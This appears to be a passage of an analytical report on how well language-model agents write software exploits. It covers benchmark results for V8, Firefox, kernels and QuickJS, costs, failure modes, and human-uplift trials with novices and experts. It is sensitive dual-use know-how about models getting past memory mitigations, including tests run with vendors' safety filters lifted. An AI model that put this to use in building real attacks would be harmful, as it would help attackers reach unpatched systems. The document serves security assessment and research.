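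Zhu and colleagues saw a similar drop with an agent designed for Cybench, a widely used set of 40 CTF tasks. Even with descriptions of the flaws and five tries, it exploited only one of their 40 web applications. They attribute this to the agent being designed for tasks with a clear target, whereas a real application has many pages and functions to explore before an attack can begin. The agents that did better used the same GPT-4o model, so a low score may reflect the agent's design as much as the model's ability to write exploits. A high CTF score may also reflect the agent's design, so an assessor should ask which tools the agent had and how many attempts each flag took.

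## Testing exploits against browsers, kernels and other hardened software

Many web flaws take a single step to exploit. One request makes the application hand over its database or it doesn't, and the attacker never needs to know where the program keeps anything in memory. When a flaw corrupts memory, the attacker still has to turn a crash into exploit primitives and then get past the mitigations. Browsers and operating-system kernels are among the hardest targets of this kind. (A kernel is the core of an operating system, with control over the hardware and every other program.)

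In one run of the test by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from a five-line JavaScript program that one of Google's automated testing tools had reported. The program tripped an internal check in a debugging version of V8, but produced only a harmless error message in the normal version, so the agent had no crash to build on. It worked out which feature of the input caused the fault and wrote a variant that read a little memory outside the permitted area. It tried and failed to read the flag directly, then extended its read to the program's whole memory, located the system functions it needed, and made V8 run the helper program that reveals the flag. The researchers had switched off address randomisation and V8's sandbox for this run. GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded when they switched these defences back on.

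### *ExploitGym* with mitigations off and on

Wang and colleagues set 898 exploit-writing tasks. They took 520 from ordinary programs in 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Each agent received the source code, the compiled target, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had one two-hour attempt, with no limit on how often it could test code on the target or reset it. An attempt succeeded if the agent ran unauthorised code and returned the flag, and a second agent judged that it had used the intended flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic lifted their usual safety filters for the main tests.

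The last column of the table gives the successes that survived when the team ran the solved tasks again with mitigations on.

| Model | Programs (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All (898) | Failed | Worked with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) | 741 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) | 778 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) | 844 | 3 |
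| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) | 883 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) | 886 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) | 891 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) | 894 | 0 |

Even the best model failed on 741 tasks, more than four in five. These can't all be counted as unfinished exploits, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the team has no reference solutions for most of them. At least 82 of the 741 tasks were possible, because other runs, including some longer ones, solved them. All the runs together solved 239 tasks.

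The table also leaves out attacks through a different flaw. Counting these, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, each about a quarter of the tasks. Often the agent had found a more powerful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Such an attack is just as useful to an attacker, but the table's lower counts are more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

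Every target used address randomisation. Ordinary programs also had stack canaries, V8 had its sandbox, and the kernel limited what unprivileged programs may do. With these mitigations on, 29 per cent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 18 per cent of GPT-5.5's still worked. The surviving exploits used known gaps in the mitigations.

Some of that drop may be luck, though, because an agent that solved a task once might have failed it on a second try even with the mitigations off. Tasks that an agent failed the first time were not retried. Mythos Preview's 45 successes are 5 per cent of all 898 tasks, which is a fair but rough estimate of its success rate for one attempt against these defences.

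In a six-hour version of the test, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Some of Mythos Preview's failures therefore needed only more time. Money is a better measure of wasted effort than time. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 each on average, but the average over all tasks was about $35. The 898 runs therefore cost roughly $31,000, or nearly $260 for each exploit obtained.

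### Chrome's JavaScript engine with its sandbox on

Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 V8 bugs, with every mitigation in the standard release left on. For each bug, Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit against the deployed version. The agents received the patch and a short description, but no input that triggers the bug. Each model had three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by one tool call, such as a command.

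The test awards 16 flags across five stages, from executing the faulty lines to running code of the attacker's choice. The checks for primitives and for control use a new random challenge each time, and a submission must pass three rounds with different memory layouts to earn credit. No language model judges the submissions. The table counts the bugs on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs.

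| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
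| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine models executed the code changed by the patch on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, which is fairly easy because the patch shows where to look. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, went on to run its own code on 18 bugs. The eight public models did not manage this on any bug. GPT-5.5 came closest, taking control of V8's flow of execution on one. When Lee and Brumley repeated the test with Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on that bug.

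Four of the better public models triggered more than half of the bugs and built primitives from 10 to 16 of them, but almost none of those primitives led outside the sandbox. By contrast, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could both build primitives and combine them into a complete attack, which concerned them most about the model.

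More turns would probably not have helped the public models get much further, since their failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. With reminders during the run, GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13 but got no further, while Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs instead of 18.

Mythos Preview also had three runs at each bug, and one success was enough to count. On the median bug among the 18 it exploited, it succeeded in two of the three runs, so a single run would probably exploit about 30 per cent of the 41 bugs instead of 44 per cent. Runs cost $204 on average, so three runs on all 41 bugs cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each bug exploited.

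These rates are high compared with those from Wang and colleagues' tests, where Mythos Preview solved V8 tasks only 9 per cent of the time with mitigations on. The difference has several likely causes. Wang and colleagues withheld the patch and allowed one run of two hours, whereas in the other test Mythos Preview took just over two hours on average to build its first primitive beyond the sandbox. Many of their V8 bugs also came from automated testing, which tends to find crashes that nobody can exploit.

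Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure which exact software version the victim runs, or whether it could get a useful payload past security software. All nine models date from May 2026 or earlier, so anyone assessing a newer model would have to run the benchmark again. The code and test containers are public.

### Two flaws behind most of the Firefox exploits

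Anthropic's accounts of its work on Firefox show that its models found flaws much more easily than they exploited them. Anthropic reported that in a project with Mozilla, the browser's maker, Opus 4.6 identified a serious memory flaw in the JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values in use, but did not finish the exploit.

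*Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the results, puts the number of attempts at 250. Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and ran five trials for each. The model received the crashes and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine in a test program that imitated part of the browser. To succeed, it had to copy a secret to another folder, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The summary gives Mythos Preview a success rate of 72.4 per cent, which matches Anthropic's count of 181 full exploits. Mythos Preview therefore failed to produce a full exploit in 69 trials, and in 40 of those it did not reach even partial success. Opus 4.6 failed to produce one in 248 trials.

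The test program lacked outer defences such as the sandbox that separates Firefox's web-page processes from the rest of the computer, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's machine without more work.

Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to run its own code in the 181 full successes, and most of those successes depended on two of the bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent, but the share of trials with at least partial success hardly changed, at 85 per cent. If there were again 250 trials, 11 succeeded fully and about 200 ended with some control but no finished exploit.

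The 72 per cent figure is the chance that a run succeeds when two easily exploited flaws are available. That may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one good flaw, but 4 per cent is the better guide to how often the model can exploit a given Firefox flaw. The summary needs some caution because it shows Sonnet 4.6 scoring higher after the easiest bugs were removed, which suggests that two rows were swapped. Its main figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview do match Anthropic's.

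Carlini and colleagues saw a similar gap when the models also had to find the flaws. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades and a handful in the next two. It took full control of the program's flow in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 never took control. In separate work, Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not turn it into a working exploit.

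### A small engine behind strong mitigations

Agents found a smaller JavaScript engine, QuickJS, much easier to exploit, even with strong mitigations around it. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) built agents on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a flaw in QuickJS. According to *Anamnesis*, the published code for the experiments, the agents started from a bug report and an input that triggers the flaw. Nobody had published an exploit, because another of Heelan's agents had only just found the flaw.

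Heelan set six scenarios with different mitigations and goals, such as opening a command session or writing a file. Some scenarios barred the agents from using fixed memory positions in the exploit. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. In the hardest, the exploit had to write a given text to a file, although Heelan had removed all the engine's file functions and added a sandbox that blocked other programs from starting. GPT-5.2 needed about three hours and 50 million tokens to solve it. That run cost $50, or closer to $150 counting the parallel runs.

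The success rate of single runs is less clear, because Heelan reports ten runs per agent and more than 40 distinct exploits but does not say how many runs failed. If each agent ran ten times on every scenario, there were 120 runs, and 40 exploits would mean about a third succeeded. This is a guess, since one run might have produced several exploits.

Heelan cautions that QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the agents got past the mitigations only through gaps that human exploit developers already know, although the complete chains were new. Together with the V8 results, this suggests that the difficulty of writing an exploit "with mitigations on" varies widely. Opus 4.5 got past several defences around a small engine, while the newer Opus 4.7 escaped V8's sandbox only when given reminders, and only on one bug.

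Heelan also explains that an attacker might not mind a high failure rate when testing on a private copy of the software with a quick automatic check, because failed runs only use up tokens. This argument is weaker once the agent is inside someone's network, where one wrong step can end the attack.

### A vendor's claim about a freely available model

Restrictions on the strongest models would matter much less if any attacker could get such results from a downloadable model. Anyday Security, a security company, comes close to claiming this in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead*, a post dated 11 November 2026. The company gave GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, the advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. It says the model "exploited" more than 200 of them, "reaching at least a reproducible crash".

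The post does not report how many of the 200 went beyond a crash, or exactly how many flaws the company tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for working exploits. It reports that 80 per cent of the working exploits had no public counterpart, which could mean 8 exploits out of 10 or 160 out of 200. It also does not specify whether the median cost of $25.42 includes failed runs.

Anyday Security describes one case in detail, a flaw in the kernel's networking code. GLM-5.3 triggered the flaw, and a memory-checking tool confirmed it. The company then says that "our pipeline" gained write access to kernel memory and obtained higher privileges, but does not explain how much of that step the model did and how much the company's own software or staff did.

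The post promotes the company's own service, ExploitTotal.ai, and offers no independent check, though the company says verified defenders can download the exploits, so outsiders could test them. In Lee and Brumley's test, the earlier GLM-5.1 triggered 13 of the 41 V8 bugs and exploited none, which makes the crashes believable and many full exploits less so. GLM-5.3 may be considerably better. For now, the claim is reasonable evidence that a downloadable model can reproduce many published memory flaws, but little evidence of how many it can turn into attacks.

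### Kernel primitives with and without a proof of concept

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* measured how much it helps to have the trigger already, using 45 tasks (25 on Linux and 20 on Windows) drawn from 40 published flaws. The agent had to produce one primitive, such as revealing where the kernel sits in memory or writing a chosen value to a chosen address, but did not have to take over the machine. The check used new targets for each run, so an agent could not succeed by copying values from an old exploit.

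In both settings the agents received a description of the flaw and the patch, and in one they also received a working proof of concept. They had a single run per task, with up to 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. The table lists the five strongest of the eleven combinations of agent program and model, and the total for all eleven.

| Agent and model | Linux, no PoC | Linux, with PoC | Windows, no PoC | Windows, with PoC |
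|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| All eleven | 34 of 275 | 80 of 275 | 3 of 220 | 33 of 220 |

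Across both systems, the proof of concept roughly tripled the number of successes, from 37 to 113 out of 495. An attacker who finds a public proof-of-concept crash for a kernel flaw therefore gains a lot, but most of these agents still could not turn the crash into a working exploit.

Every Windows task required a write to a chosen address, which no Linux task did, and the agents had no Windows source code to read, so the results do not prove that Windows is harder to attack. Opus 4.6 solved only one of 193 kernel tasks in *ExploitGym*, but those tasks required a full takeover from inside a sandbox, with a flag as proof, and provided no patch to read. These differences may explain why the model looks stronger here.

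The team also repeated the test with the proof of concept five times for GPT-5.4. On Linux, the model solved 8 to 13 tasks per run and 21 different tasks in total. If the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved about 23, so most of its Linux failures look like bad luck that another run could fix. On Windows, it solved 3 to 6 tasks per run but only 7 different tasks in total, compared with the 15 predicted by the same calculation. Running the agent again would solve few of the other 13 Windows tasks.

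The agent program matters as well as the model. With the same instructions and tools, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode when it had the proof of concept. In the tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made more than three times as many attempts to run code as Claude Code did, but submitted a result for checking in only half of those tasks. On Windows the two programs did about equally well.

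### Failures that remain once the code runs

Code that fails to run does not appear among the main reasons for failure in any of these tests. The kernel study sorts its failures into three modes. "Incorrect exploit logic" means that the code ran but never demonstrably reached the flaw. "Crash without primitive" means that the code triggered the flaw, or a related fault, but got nothing usable from it. "Early termination" means that the agent gave up before using all its tool calls. The counts below are totals from the study's detailed results for the runs without a proof of concept. Each failure falls under one of the first two modes, and many also ended early.

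| | Failures | Incorrect logic | Crash without primitive | Also ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven combinations | 458 | 374 | 84 | 356 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 39 | 23 | 16 | 31 |

The totals largely reflect weak models. Five combinations solved nothing without a proof of concept, and they account for 225 of the 458 failures. They usually gave up after writing code that missed the flaw. Opus 4.6 seldom gave up. On Linux, it crashed the kernel without gaining a primitive in 7 failures and missed the flaw in 4. So as models improve, more of the work left to an attacker comes after the crash.

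In one of those 7 failures, Opus 4.6 had to find the kernel's position in memory. It built the necessary system messages by hand, corrected several mistakes in them, and triggered the flaw reliably. The flaw left the kernel using memory it had already released, so the agent tried to fill that memory with something it could read back. It chose objects of the right size but the wrong internal structure, and kept trying variations until its 200 calls ran out. No error message could have shown that the whole approach was wrong. This failure counts as wrong exploit logic in this report, and only an exploit developer is likely to fix it.

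Target mismatch also remains a problem, often in exploits that appear to work. In Lee and Brumley's main test, agents submitted 429 pieces of code with a fixed memory address written into them. Such code may work on the run in which the agent learned or guessed the address, then fail when the memory layout changes. The three-round check rejected all of them. A looser check might have passed some, and an attacker would have discovered the fault only when the exploit crashed the victim's browser.

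Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. These early stops are harder to interpret, because the models must sometimes have been right. More persistence helps only occasionally. When the kernel team gave GPT-5.4 up to 600 calls and firmer instructions on five Windows tasks it had failed, it solved one, on call 317.

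A person who takes over from such an agent doesn't know whether to trust its conclusion. Experts misjudge these cases too. On one V8 bug, Mythos Preview completed an attack using an approach that Lee and the author of the original exploit had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

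## Measuring the repair work left to novices and experts

Benchmarks can show how many exploits an agent leaves unfinished, but not who could finish them or how long that would take. Researchers have to watch people do this work to find out, and few have.

### Designing a trial of human repair

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for research that measures how access to AI changes people's performance, through randomised controlled trials or similar methods. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI. If people chose for themselves, the keener ones might pick it more often, and they would probably do better anyway. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates:

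Δ = p_AI − p_control.

A trial to measure repair work would give every participant a private copy of the target. Everyone in one group would also get the same failed exploits, while a second group would get only a description of each flaw. If the second group finished as often as the first, the faulty code would not have saved any work.

Researchers should report results for novices and penetration testers separately, because a combined average would not accurately describe either group. They should test participants before the trial to sort them into skill tiers, since people often misjudge their own ability, and then randomly assign participants within each tier to the study's conditions.

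Averaging repair time over only the participants who finish understates it. Suppose four of ten novices finish in about three hours and the other six are still working when the trial stops after eight. The average for those who finished is three hours, although most of the novices needed more than eight. Timing should end when an independent check confirms success, rather than when the participant reports it.

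Finally, researchers have to record what happened and how long it took each time the participant changes a line, supplies a fact about the target, rejects a suggestion or tells the model to try something else.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a log of roughly this kind. In a study lasting almost a year, a computer science student with no hacking experience worked on CTF challenges with an agent and recorded the failed strategies and the time spent on each. The student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years' experience of operating computer systems. The comparison figures came from 29 people who reported their own times on the same national contest. The study is a useful model for such a log, but one person's results are weak evidence about novices in general.

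Most trials record only whether people completed a task. Someone who finishes after six hours may have spent five learning how networks work and one fixing code, and someone who fails may never have had code worth fixing. An assessor therefore has to infer the repair effort from completion rates, speed and any notes the researchers made on the work.

### RAND's trial with chatbots from 2025

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the largest of these trials from RAND, a nonprofit research institution. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three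 attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain them.

An invented example shows how little a trial of this size can establish about one tier. Suppose that it has 40 novices in each group, and that 30 per cent finish without AI and 48 per cent with it. The standard error of the difference is

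√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.48 × 0.52/40) ≈ 0.11,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39 points. AI might have made no difference, or it might have more than doubled the number of novices who finished. Comparing the tiers is harder still, because the gap between 18 and 5 points has a standard error of its own, about 15 points if both tiers are this size. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call the evidence that novices gain more "limited".

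Completion rates on the harder chains measure uplift even less well. A participant who got stuck on the last step counts as a failure, just like one who never got started. If AI helped many people who would never have started to reach the last step, but not to finish it, the completion rate would not change.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to go on, more than it helped them with every later step. If the chatbots had been good at getting faulty exploits to work, one would expect larger gains on later questions, where that work usually comes. But people who gave up early never reached those questions, so the later results may partly reflect who was still trying.

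Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. Because the comparison covers only people who finished, it could overstate or understate the speedup. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish a challenge they would otherwise have failed, their slow times would have raised the AI group's average and hidden part of the gain.

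Refusals also took up time. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those participants (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. An intervention log would list that time separately from repair, because refusals depend on the model's rules rather than the quality of its code.

### The same challenges with an agent

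RAND repeated the challenges with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and got very different results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour and that the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to work around hung processes.

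Sperisen and colleagues conclude that attacks that non-experts could not carry out in 2025 are now possible for anyone who can install Claude Code. The earlier trial supports part of this conclusion. Technically trained people using chatbots failed to complete the harder chains, so the agent did not succeed simply because the challenges were easy. On these targets, the agent also left almost no code for a person to repair.

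The comparison is weaker as evidence about novices because the retest changed three things at once: it used newer models, software that could run its own commands, and researchers instead of recruited participants. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution and could probably tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might also be able to tell the difference, since that is closer to ordinary computer trouble than to hacking. But nobody randomly assigned novices to work with or without Claude Code, so the retest measures what the agent can do, not how much it improves a novice's results.

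Its time and cost figures may also be a little low if they include a run in which one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this run as a warning about systems that nobody has fully cleaned up after an attack.

A larger limitation is that nobody was defending the targets by watching for failed logins, blocking the agent's address or disconnecting a machine that behaved oddly. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests probably need active defenders, but acknowledge that such tests cost more and depend on how good the defenders are. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is plausible for a neglected, unmonitored server, but less so for a monitored network, where failed attempts can reveal an agent.

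### Novices with generated code

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues came closer to measuring what a novice can do with a model's code. In their trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight offensive tasks. They had help from code written by mid-2025 models in some attempts and used only the internet in the others. Each task had several steps. Experts had checked that the steps were feasible, and the team recorded how far each person got.

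People with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The whole interval is above zero, so the code probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and either group was equally likely to do better on each task, the group with the code would do better on at least seven tasks about 3.5 per cent of the time.

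A second analysis was less conclusive. It asked how likely a randomly chosen person with the code (X) was to get further than a randomly chosen person without it (Y), counting ties as half:

P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y).

Che and colleagues obtained 0.59, where 0.5 means no difference. The interval runs from 0.46 to 0.72, so this analysis does not rule out that the code had no effect. They suggest that eight tasks were too few to detect a real difference. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest a modest benefit of uncertain size.

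An attacker may gain nothing from getting one step further if the attack still fails. The same study found that most of the ten models it tested produced functionally complete code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini giving the most usable output, yet novices with generated code gained less than one step on average. This may be because much of the remaining work lay outside the code, in running it, fitting it to the target and recognising whether it had worked. The trial did not measure those activities separately, and not every task was an exploit.

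Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. The code may not have caused all of that improvement. If the team identified weak performers by their scores without the code, the group would include people who had had a bad day and would have improved on the next task with or without help.

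### Corrections by Forescout's testers

Forescout, a security company, describes the repairs in more detail than any of the trials. Between February and April 2025, its researchers tested over 50 models while acting as opportunistic attackers who knew a little about exploit development. IT Security Guru's *Forescout Vedere Labs shows “vibe hacking” isn’t quite the threat* (2025) reported the results that July. The two exploit tasks used small programs from a public hacking game, one with a simple memory overflow and the other with a misused text-formatting function. A tester ran the commands the model suggested, gave it the output and tried each task up to five times.

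Forescout gives failure rates of 66 per cent on the first task and 93 per cent on the second. These are shares of models, not of exploits, and the second one needs care. The published tables cover 44 models. On the first task 29 of them failed, which is 66 per cent. On the second, 41 did not succeed, which is 93 per cent, but 28 of those never tried it, mostly because they had failed the first. Of the 16 that did try, 13 failed, or 81 per cent. (The tables leave out Claude Sonnet 3.7, which according to the text solved the first task and failed the second. Including it hardly changes the rates.)

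The successful attempts also needed human help. The table gives examples from these attempts, except in the fourth row, which describes guidance during the tests in general. The last column applies the three classes of mistake from earlier in the report.

| What the tester did | Model | Class of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotation marks and the version of the programming language | o3-mini-high | Code-level |
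| Replaced placeholders with values from the model's own output | DeepSeek V3 | Target mismatch |
| Widened a range of values that the model had set too narrowly | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Target mismatch |
| Stopped the model from using a method that could not work on the program | Several | Wrong exploit logic |
| Recovered and debugged instructions from earlier attempts | Grok 3 | Mixed |

A general programmer could make the repairs in the first row, and a patient novice who knew what the placeholders meant could make those in the second. But in the fourth row, the tester had to understand both the method and the target well enough to see that the method did not suit the target, even as the model confidently recommended it. Forescout warns that this confident tone can mislead inexperienced attackers, who are the most likely to depend on the model.

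The effort varied greatly between models. DeepSeek V3's exploit for the first task worked without debugging once the tester had filled in the values. On the second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempt failed after more than two hours of dialogue, and its third produced a working exploit. OpenAI's o1 reacted to errors only when the tester asked it to after each failure.

The testers corrected several small mistakes themselves without telling the model, because they did not want to distract it. A researcher who had only the chat records would miss these repairs and credit the model with more work than it did, so an intervention log has to cover what the person does outside the chat.

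### The rerun a year later

In 2026 Forescout gave the same tasks to eight newer models working as agents, with a command line and analysis tools. It wrote the instructions as an inexperienced attacker might. Four of the eight produced a working exploit for the first task without human guidance: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also solved the second. Three others got no further than crashing the first program, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both tasks.

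The difference between these results and the earlier 66 and 93 per cent does not reliably measure a year's progress, because the first study included many small or badly made models, while the second tested newcomers that did well on other benchmarks and successors to the previous year's best performers. The change in the human's part of the work is clearer. In 2025 even the best models needed a tester to carry out and correct their instructions, but a year later two models did both tasks without that help.

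Gemini 3 Pro failed the second task, which the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved with a person's guidance. Forescout suggests that the tester's small corrections had kept the older model on course. Working alone, the newer model sometimes abandoned its original plan while fixing a trivial error in a command. A person might have saved the run with a few seconds of attention at the right moment, but they would have had to notice that the plan had changed.

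Forescout concludes that the strongest models now let inexperienced attackers write exploits. As in RAND's retest, specialists set up the tools and ran the tests, and the programs came from a public game whose solutions the models may have seen in training. The claim is plausible for small, unprotected programs like these. The company also reports that experienced criminals now coach newcomers in using AI, so a novice who gets stuck may have help beyond the model.

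### How expertise changes the use of a model

Novices and experts ask the same model for different things. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. Participants could use an assistant built on three Claude models, and the team analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of the participants.

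Before the contest, most participants said they wanted to understand commands before running them. During it, they usually ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the result, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions after reading them. Even participants with a lot of expertise worked this way. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought such users were doing little more than passing commands and results between the model and the computer.

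That may be enough for easy repairs. On harder challenges, people with little security knowledge gave the model too little context at the start, so it took a wrong approach, and they kept refining that approach even though it could not work. Experts told the model what they suspected, picked out the relevant part of an error message or a tool's output, and reported details it could not get any other way. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

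Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the model the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13 per cent of the time, compared with a 27 per cent success rate for novice AI users in general. The teams made these requests in the same conversation, so earlier wrong answers remained in the model's context, which made the attempts a poor substitute for the independent tries that a benchmark allows.

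Users with more AI experience did better, succeeding in 62 per cent of the tasks they brought to the assistant and running into fewer of its errors. But Tang and colleagues measured that experience by asking people how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, so the measure partly reflects skill in security.

The paper also reports that 64 per cent of the participants with little security expertise but high AI expertise achieved intermediate or high scores. That figure conflicts with the paper's own participant counts, which allow for only three people in that group, because no whole number of people out of three makes 64 per cent. The general pattern may well hold, but an assessor should not use that number.

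One participant with no knowledge of the contest's subjects solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers in later requests. Afterwards, the participant said the biggest obstacle had been not knowing what to ask.

Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to agents running the same Claude models. The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points in about four hours for about $95, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The participants also had access to Sonnet 4.5, so many teams were probably limited by how they used the model rather than by what it could do. RAND's change from chatbots to agents therefore looks more important. However, the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and as a group they did worse than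 the human teams at reverse engineering, which is reconstructing how a compiled program operates.

Results from a much larger contest suggest that AI can widen the gap between experts and novices. In NeuroGrid, a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. By contrast, RAND and Che et al. found hints that less-skilled people gained more.

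Both patterns could be real. An expert would succeed at an easy task anyway, so only a novice has much to gain from AI there. On a hard task, the model's output may be useful only to someone who can tell which parts are wrong. The contest is not enough evidence to confirm this, because nothing suggests that teams were randomly assigned to use AI, and the figures come from the company that ran it.

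### Expert hours in a Chrome exploit

The clearest record of expert labour comes from a single project. In April 2026 a researcher at the security firm Hacktron asked Claude Opus to build an exploit for an old version of Chrome's JavaScript engine that the chat program Discord was still using. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports that the work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The finished exploit opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs.

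The researcher spent the 20 hours noticing when Claude was repeating itself, ending unproductive sessions and pointing Claude towards better targets. The researcher did not write the code, operate the debugger or explain how the engine worked. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed.

Hacktron calls this role "purely operational", which understates the skill involved. Claude had examined the flaw that eventually worked but did not identify it as easier than the others. The researcher did, and told Claude to concentrate on it. The researcher also chose the second flaw, whose details were already public. A novice could have ended a session that seemed stuck, but would have struggled to judge which of dozens of browser flaws was worth another day. The researcher also knew how to exploit one flaw that Claude could not, but neither of them could exploit another.

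Cyber Security News reports that Claude lost track of long conversations and guessed positions in memory instead of checking them, and that the researcher had to keep feeding debugger output back to the model. But Hacktron's own account, which is the better source on this point, says the researcher only typed messages and never touched the debugger.

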